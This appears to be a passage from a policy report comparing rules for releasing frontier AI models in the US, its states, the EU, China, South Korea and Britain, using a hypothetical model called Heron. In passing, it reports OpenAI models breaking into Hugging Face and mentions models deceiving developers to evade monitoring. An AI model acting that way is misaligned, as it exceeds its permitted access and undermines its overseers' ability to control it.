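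Members of Congress also asked about the legal basis. In a letter of 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the export statute requires before officials label something an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law hadn't required one. The company Legion Legaltech had sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a model isn't an export.

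### GPT-5.6 and its first 20 partners

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

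OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, and that the company would start with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026).

The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access at the government's request. It objected to making this "the long-term default", arguing that it would deprive users, businesses and cyber defenders of the best tools. It agreed to the limits because it thought this was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

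OpenAI's own tests had put the strongest version, Sol, below the company's critical threshold for hacking. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working exploit by itself. The company had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. The White House offices didn't say whether they thought that was enough or had a number of their own in mind.

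CAISI ran more tests over the next two weeks, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the government's "green light", and the company announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the phrase in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

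### How voluntary was it?

Anthropic was compelled, regardless of what the June order says about licences. The company faced criminal penalties if it kept serving foreign users, and it said at the time that it disagreed.

OpenAI's case is less clear. Fortune (2026) notes that the company called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, and nobody has produced a letter threatening it. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a rival's models offline without warning. OpenAI said it agreed because this would get GPT-5.6 to the public sooner, which makes sense only if it expected a refusal to cause more delay.

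Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the arrangement to Yicai as a system of soft compliance. In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. No developer has tested this by refusing openly, so the evidence consists of two cases and a good deal of inference. Even so, a cautious adviser would have told Heron's lawyers in July 2026 that the company could not safely turn down a White House request.

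An informal system like this also lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law could provide. The White House maintains that it does not grant permission for releases, so by its own account it never refuses permission and has no refusals to explain.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline, but the White House wouldn't say what was in the document or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through it in private with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Gao reports that attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the text may not have been quite final.

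The known details of the framework come from people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. During the 30-day review, the model must be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can access it and detailed logs of everyone who does. Officials from several offices take part in the review, and no single agency runs it.

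Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This is sensible because a model can change a great deal in its last weeks of training, but it leaves developers little time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

The framework excludes open-weight models and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once they have been released. If Heron's developer planned to release it both through an API and as a download, officials could spend 30 days reviewing the API version while the download went online without federal review.

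The practical case for the exclusion is that a voluntary scheme depends on developers who want to be on good terms with the US government, and the makers of the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A 30-day wait that applied only to American developers of open models would help their Chinese competitors and do little for safety.

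American developers of open models are divided over being left out. Fortune (2026) reports that some see an advantage in facing fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering whether to include open-weight models. These models would need a different process, because a short list of trusted partners would have little effect once anyone can download the file.

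The White House said it would share the framework's details only with participating companies. In a letter on 9 September, 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but said it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure.

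The letter argues that a process known only to the largest companies could entrench them at the expense of smaller and open-source developers. It also says Congress can't sensibly legislate on the subject without knowing what the administration already does. Five Democratic senators had made a similar complaint before the August meeting, asking for the criteria and the grounds for the action against Anthropic.

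In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy describes a lawsuit it filed on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, seeking information about the framework, the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, writes that pressure to publish the framework had grown after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. CBS News (2026) found the text still unpublished on 10 September, as did Conner in October, and there is no sign of a release since.

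The June order makes the hacking benchmark classified, which is a fair reason to hide the test questions and perhaps the threshold. It doesn't justify hiding the timetable, the names of the participating offices, or what a company can do if it disagrees, because an attacker would learn nothing useful from those.

### Who the testers answer to

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release, and its researchers examined Fable 5's safeguards. CAISI is the closest thing the United States has to a federal examiner of AI models, so its independence matters more than one would expect for such a small organization.

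In June the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was either short or partial, because CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 23 July. CAISI's findings on Fable 5, however, reached the public only through Anthropic.

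In November the Associated Press reported that staff of the centre, now called CAISSI, were reporting to the White House. The two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 are also in the White House. If testers answer to people who want a particular result, a harsh finding about one company and a mild one about another will both look political, even when the tests were sound. Publishing the tests would help, as would a director whom the president can't easily dismiss, but neither the June order nor the CAISI agreements provide for such a director.

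Responsibility above the testers is also divided. The national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary jointly lead the work, according to Gao, so a developer with a complaint would not know which of them to contact.

### Must anyone say yes?

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals for a more formal system, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues. The proposals differ on whether a developer must wait for an official's approval.

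| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Must anyone approve a release? |
|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | In force, voluntary | No, and the White House says it grants no permission |
| FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan | House bill from July, since revised | No, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Senate bill of 3 December | Yes, for advanced models |
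| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | No general approval step, but the government could block a dangerous model |

An official can stop Heron under either a power to block or an approval requirement, but the two differ when the official does nothing. If the regulator has only a power to block, Heron goes on sale while its file sits unread, whereas an approval requirement makes it wait. An office that can afford about seven examinations a year would often leave files unread, so the choice between the two rules could matter more than anything the examiners find.

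The difference is greatest for models with downloadable weights, because blocking a release does little after the first day. A bill without an approval step could address this by requiring developers to notify the regulator some weeks before they post any weights and allowing the regulator to object during that time.

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. That could leave developers in much the same position as Anthropic in June, facing a government that can stop a model without having stated its criteria in advance. Without a standard, a company can't design Heron to comply, and a court would have little basis for reviewing the official's decision.

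Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a compulsory release certificate. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a government official would have to sign the decision. The bill would also give the Commerce Department, which suspended Fable 5 without an interagency review, much more power over releases. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the law protects the new regulator from interference by the Commerce Secretary.

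The SAFE AI Act relies more on government evaluators, whom it would place in developers' offices. It would also make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which neither a pre-release test nor a certificate can do. Evaluators who followed Heron's training would know about a problem months before the developer applied to release anything.

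However, most of the bill's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028. Anthropic released four generations of Mythos in less than eight months of 2026, so the models being evaluated by then might be very different from those Congress had in mind.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. That matters to developers because several states already have rules for frontier models, and OpenAI in particular wants one national standard to replace them.

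The two proposals that are already bills will lapse if they don't pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a month before that date, so its supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Until a bill passes, the White House can keep asking companies to hold models back, and the Commerce Department can try another letter like the one it sent to Anthropic.

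## Release rules in US states, the EU, China and South Korea

Suppose Heron's developer wants to launch both the API and download versions on 1 February 2027. The main training run used 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold in three American states. The developer has since used another 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model on coding tasks. The three states count that later training, so the total of 1.16 × 10²⁶ makes Heron a "frontier model" in all of them. The developer earned $600 million in 2026, which makes it a "large frontier developer" with the full set of duties.

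### California: publish and release

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside testers and reviews all this before a release or extensive internal use. The law sets no minimum for any of these.

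By launch day, the developer must also publish a transparency report on its own website. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders took part in them. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

The developer doesn't have to show anyone the report in advance, and no official can reject it. In California, the developer could post the downloadable version of Heron as soon as the report was online, even though the imagined certifier refused it. The developer would violate SB 53 only if its own framework ruled out the release or its public statements were misleading.

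SB 53 makes a large developer's framework legally binding, since the attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't follow its own. But the developer can change the framework, and then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On the law's wording, Heron's developer could loosen its biology threshold on 20 January, release the model on 1 February and publish the change on 19 February. The launch-day report would still have to summarize the risk assessments, so the change would be hard to hide completely.

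Posting a model's weights carries the same duties as offering it through an API, because the law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying or modification. Giving outsiders access to Heron mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment.

The definition of catastrophic risk is unusually strict towards developers who argue that their model adds little danger. It leaves out information that people can already get in similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". Heron's developer can exclude a danger because a textbook gives the same instructions, but not because a rival's open model does.

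The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public doesn't see these summaries.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of the weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm generally has to come from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts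 if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody was hurt. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 didn't cover the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 1% of what Heron's main training run cost. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Only large developers are liable, although smaller companies that train a frontier model must also publish the basic report.

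### A year of SB 53

The law has little enforcement record to judge it by. California's annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports don't begin until January 2027. *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, is largely about choices the state still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. It concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

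*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify that companies comply, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Whistleblowers are therefore important. If one of Heron's risk assessors reasonably believes that the launch creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the assessor can tell the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it. The protection covers only employees who work on these risks, so an engineer who works on something else and notices a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

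AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of the three state laws, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair argument for requiring the reports but a weaker one for leaving out an auditor, since an auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework without the state writing any technical rules.

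Some Californian lawmakers want much more regulation, and on 7 December 2026 they introduced several bills. Mowshowitz (2026) examines them in *RTFB*. He expects AB 1, the ASSURE Act, to pass in roughly its present form and says it would bring SB 53 closer to what he thinks it should have been. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a proposal to station independent auditors inside the leading companies.

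California's SB 27 would limit the computing power companies devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and make companies wait before using a new model for that research. Another bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. The state's attorney general is backing a bill with "speed limits" on AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. None of these bills is law, so none would affect Heron's launch in February.

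### New York and Illinois

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a month before Heron's launch. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still showed that start date on 24 October.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's rules on frameworks and release reports but is stricter about incidents. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. If Heron caused a reportable incident and staff recognized it at 9 a.m. on 1 March, the developer would have to report it to New York by 9 a.m. on 4 March, but would have until 16 March to report it to California. New York's maximum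 fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The law also creates an office, funded by large developers, within the Department of Financial Services. The office can require further reporting or publication by issuing rules, without a new state law.

In New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licence, but the form covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not evidence about the model. Heron's developer faces a fine of $1,000 a day if it doesn't file. Once it files a complete form, the law gives the office no power to block Heron for having biology scores that are too high.

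Illinois has a similar filing rule and is the first state to require an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in two stages, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. From January 2027, developers must publish a report with each new model and report an incident within 72 hours. From January 2028, 11 months after Heron's launch, they must also publish a framework and hire an auditor.

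The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a competent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's framework and reporting rules. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises without taking notes.

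The auditor then writes a report on the developer's compliance, any material deviations and its internal controls. The lead auditor signs it, "certifying the results of the audit". The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It also sends a redacted copy to the state.

This is the closest thing to certification in American state law, but the auditor certifies its findings about the company rather than certifying Heron. The audit is annual, so a developer could release three models between audits. The auditor also mostly checks whether the company followed its own framework. If Heron's developer had promised only to "consider" the results of biology tests, an auditor who found that it had done so would have to report compliance.

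The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old rules there. The ban on financial interests should exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it would exclude a firm like Accenture, which sells services built on the models of a company it evaluates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois doesn't license or supervise its auditors. Virginia passed a law in 2026 to study doing so.

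A company that skips the audit faces the same fines as in New York, under the text on the Illinois General Assembly's website.

Audit requirements have been hard to keep in these laws, according to CSIS. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, and New York dropped its own after fierce opposition. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes proposed a bill to restore New York's requirement (New York State Senate, 2026). Verifiers would check each large developer's compliance every year, including whether its redactions were legitimate. The verifier, rather than the company, would publish the summary. From 2029, companies could use only state-accredited verifiers, and the state could stop verifiers' staff from moving straight to jobs with developers. The bill hadn't become law by the time Heron's developer would be preparing its filing.

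Federal opposition could remove these state rules. According to CSIS, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has been less willing to block such laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on them, though a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have suspended state rules on model development for three years.

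### The European Union

Heron passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations early in its training, so the developer has already notified the Commission. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that about 15 models were between the European and American thresholds and three were above both.

The AI Act gives developers of such models four extra duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing "systemic" risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against theft and attack. Most of the detail on how to do this is in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

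If Heron's developer has signed, it follows roughly these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies systemic risks, which always include chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, hacking and large-scale manipulation.
3. It tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria it set in advance.
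4. It has independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless an exception applies.
5. It sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time the model goes on the market.

The model report is the closest European equivalent to a safety case. It must explain why the developer thinks the risks are acceptable, what safety margin remains, and what would make the reasoning fail. It must also cover the outside evaluators' work and how the developer reached its decision. For the most capable models, developers must produce a new version of the report at least every six months, which is how long Heron's imagined certificate would last.

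A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Because there are so few evaluators in the field, developers could easily use the second exception in good faith. CSIS reports that the industry thought even this version went beyond the Act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who led work on that part of the Code, said companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

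The developer doesn't need the AI Office to approve the model report before release. If the report arrives on 1 February, customers can start using Heron that day, even if officials haven't finished reading the report. In some cases the developer can send a short interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. Officials can ask questions before the report arrives, because the developer's duties begin during training.

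On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained strong powers to act after a model's release. It can demand documents from the developer. If those aren't enough, it can test the model or appoint experts to do so, through an API or with access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Heron's developer, both figures come to roughly $18 million. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the limit would be $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest single fine in New York or Illinois.

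European developers also have to report a wider range of incidents. Under the Code, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could therefore have to be reported in Europe even though nobody was injured.

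The public sees much less than the AI Office. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, but signatories publish summaries of their framework and model report only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A hospital in Lyon could learn more about Heron from the report California requires than from anything Europe requires.

The EU's open-source exemption doesn't cover the downloadable version of Heron, because it excludes models with systemic risk. Developers of smaller models don't have to give technical documentation to regulators and other companies if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the weights and a description of the model's design are public. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or that require very large companies to ask for permission. Developers of small open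 models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Code requires signatories to protect model weights from theft until they publish them. Ending the requirement at publication makes sense for security, since public weights no longer need protection from theft, but it leaves the developer's own risk assessment as the only check before release. A recall order a month later wouldn't reach copies that people had already downloaded.

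### China: 31 risks and a pass mark

If a Chinese company downloaded Heron and built a public chatbot on it, China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, would require a security assessment and a filing before the chatbot launched. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) explains that these requirements apply to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". In practice, regulators have read this to include most chatbots open to the public.

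In China, a company assesses its AI service itself or hires someone to do it, then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials can run their own tests before the file goes to the CAC's national office. The process is officially called "filing", but a company can't lawfully open a covered service to the public until the process is complete, so regulators can stop a launch by not accepting the file.

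A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, gives numbers for the assessment. It took effect in November 2025 and largely follows a technical document from 2024.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum size of test bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
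| Questions the service should answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training text that people read | No test bank | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

The test in the third row prevents a service from passing by refusing all sensitive questions. Its questions have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the chatbot must discuss them acceptably.

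Of the jurisdictions compared here, only China has published a numerical pass mark for a model's answers. Developers therefore know what score a model needs, and two assessors should reach similar results. American and European companies mostly set their own limits.

But the marks cover different risks from those a release certificate for Heron would cover. The 31 risks fall into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses. None of the tests checks whether the model can break into a computer network. The UK and US institutes found that Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company. A model with that ability could still score perfectly on all 31 risks.

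The pass mark for refusals is also low by the standards of weapons safety. A chatbot can answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions, or 5%, and still pass. At that rate, a million attempts would produce 50,000 successes, compared with at most 1,000 under the bound for Heron's API. A fixed list of questions also doesn't reflect how hard real attackers try.

The public can look up which services have completed the filing, who provides them and when each filing was accepted, but not their scores. A service that breaks the rules can face warnings, orders to fix the problem, suspension, or penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

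The measures don't apply to companies that develop a model without offering a service to the public in mainland China, so posting a model's weights doesn't require a filing. Moonshot, for example, would need a filing for a public Kimi app there, but not for the weights it uploads for the rest of the world. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model can usually complete a shorter registration instead.

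Carvao observes that China's system is closely tied to information control, while the American proposals are about security. But he thinks both governments want to look at powerful models early, in case enforcement after release comes too late.

The Chinese government may soon gain some control over model weights through export rules. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers running restricted models on computers abroad, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or API. It would exempt technology that is already public and give open-source exports a simplified licence. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register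 exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

The draft distinguishes between handing over a model and answering questions with it, almost the same distinction that critics of the American order against Fable 5 said export law should make. It doesn't settle how officials will use the licences. If they use them to examine what a model can do, China could become the first country to review powerful open weights before they leave the country. Officials could equally approve every open release as good publicity and use the controls only to keep valuable technology from rivals.

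### South Korea and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the most advanced systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Heron is large enough to be covered. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the company needs no approval to launch. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any. The Act has no general exemption for open weights. Under a separate rule for "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring, companies offering AI for those uses must try to get it verified or certified in advance, and public bodies must give preference to certified products.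 This certification is voluntary and covers a use of AI, so it wouldn't establish whether Heron's weights were safe to post.

Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023. The institute has tested models from the leading companies before release, but no law requires Heron's developer to submit the model, and the institute can't delay a launch or fine anyone. It publishes some findings and shares others privately with the company. It can download and test any open model without permission, as it did with later releases of Chinese systems. The voluntary arrangement works well while companies want the institute's help, but the institute couldn't compel Anthropic to take part when it declined a test in September 2026.

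### Who can say no?

None of these governments issues a release certificate for a general-purpose model. China comes closest to a licence, because a public service needs an accepted filing, but officials decide whether to accept it mainly on the basis of content. California and New York require disclosure and hold companies to their own promises. Illinois will also require an auditor to certify findings about the company. Besides disclosure, the EU requires developers to reduce risks and lets officials intervene, but it has no approval step. It issues certificates only for certain high-risk products, such as some medical devices that contain AI.

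For comparison, the table includes American federal review and the companies' own procedures.

| Regime | Trigger | Examiner | Power to block before release | Public record | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer; outsiders optional | None | Framework and release report | Same duties |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same as California | The developer; outsiders optional | None on safety grounds; large developers must file company details | Framework, release report and list of filers | Same duties |
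| Illinois, from January 2027 | Same as California | The developer; from 2028, an annual auditor of the company | None on safety grounds; large developers must file company details | Release report; from 2028, framework and redacted audit | Same duties |
| EU | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | The developer, usually with outsiders under the Code; the AI Office can test too | No approval step; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Training-data summary; safety summaries where needed | No exemption for models with systemic risk |
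| China, filing | A public service that could influence opinion | The provider or a firm it hires, then regulators | Yes, for the service | List of accepted services | The file is outside the system; a public service built on it is inside |
| China, draft export controls | 23 listed technologies | Commerce officials | Yes, for exports that need a licence | Not settled | Simplified licence; exempt once public |
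| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ operations, for the most advanced systems | The developer, which reports to the ministry | None | Little about individual models | No general exemption |
| Britain | The developer agrees, or the weights are public | The AI Security Institute | None | Some test results | The institute can test them without permission |
| US federal review | The developer volunteers a closed model with national security risks | Officials from several agencies | None under the framework; an export order stopped two models after release | Almost nothing | Left out |
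| Company self-approval | The company's own framework | Staff and invited outsiders | Yes, by the company's leaders | System card | The company decides |
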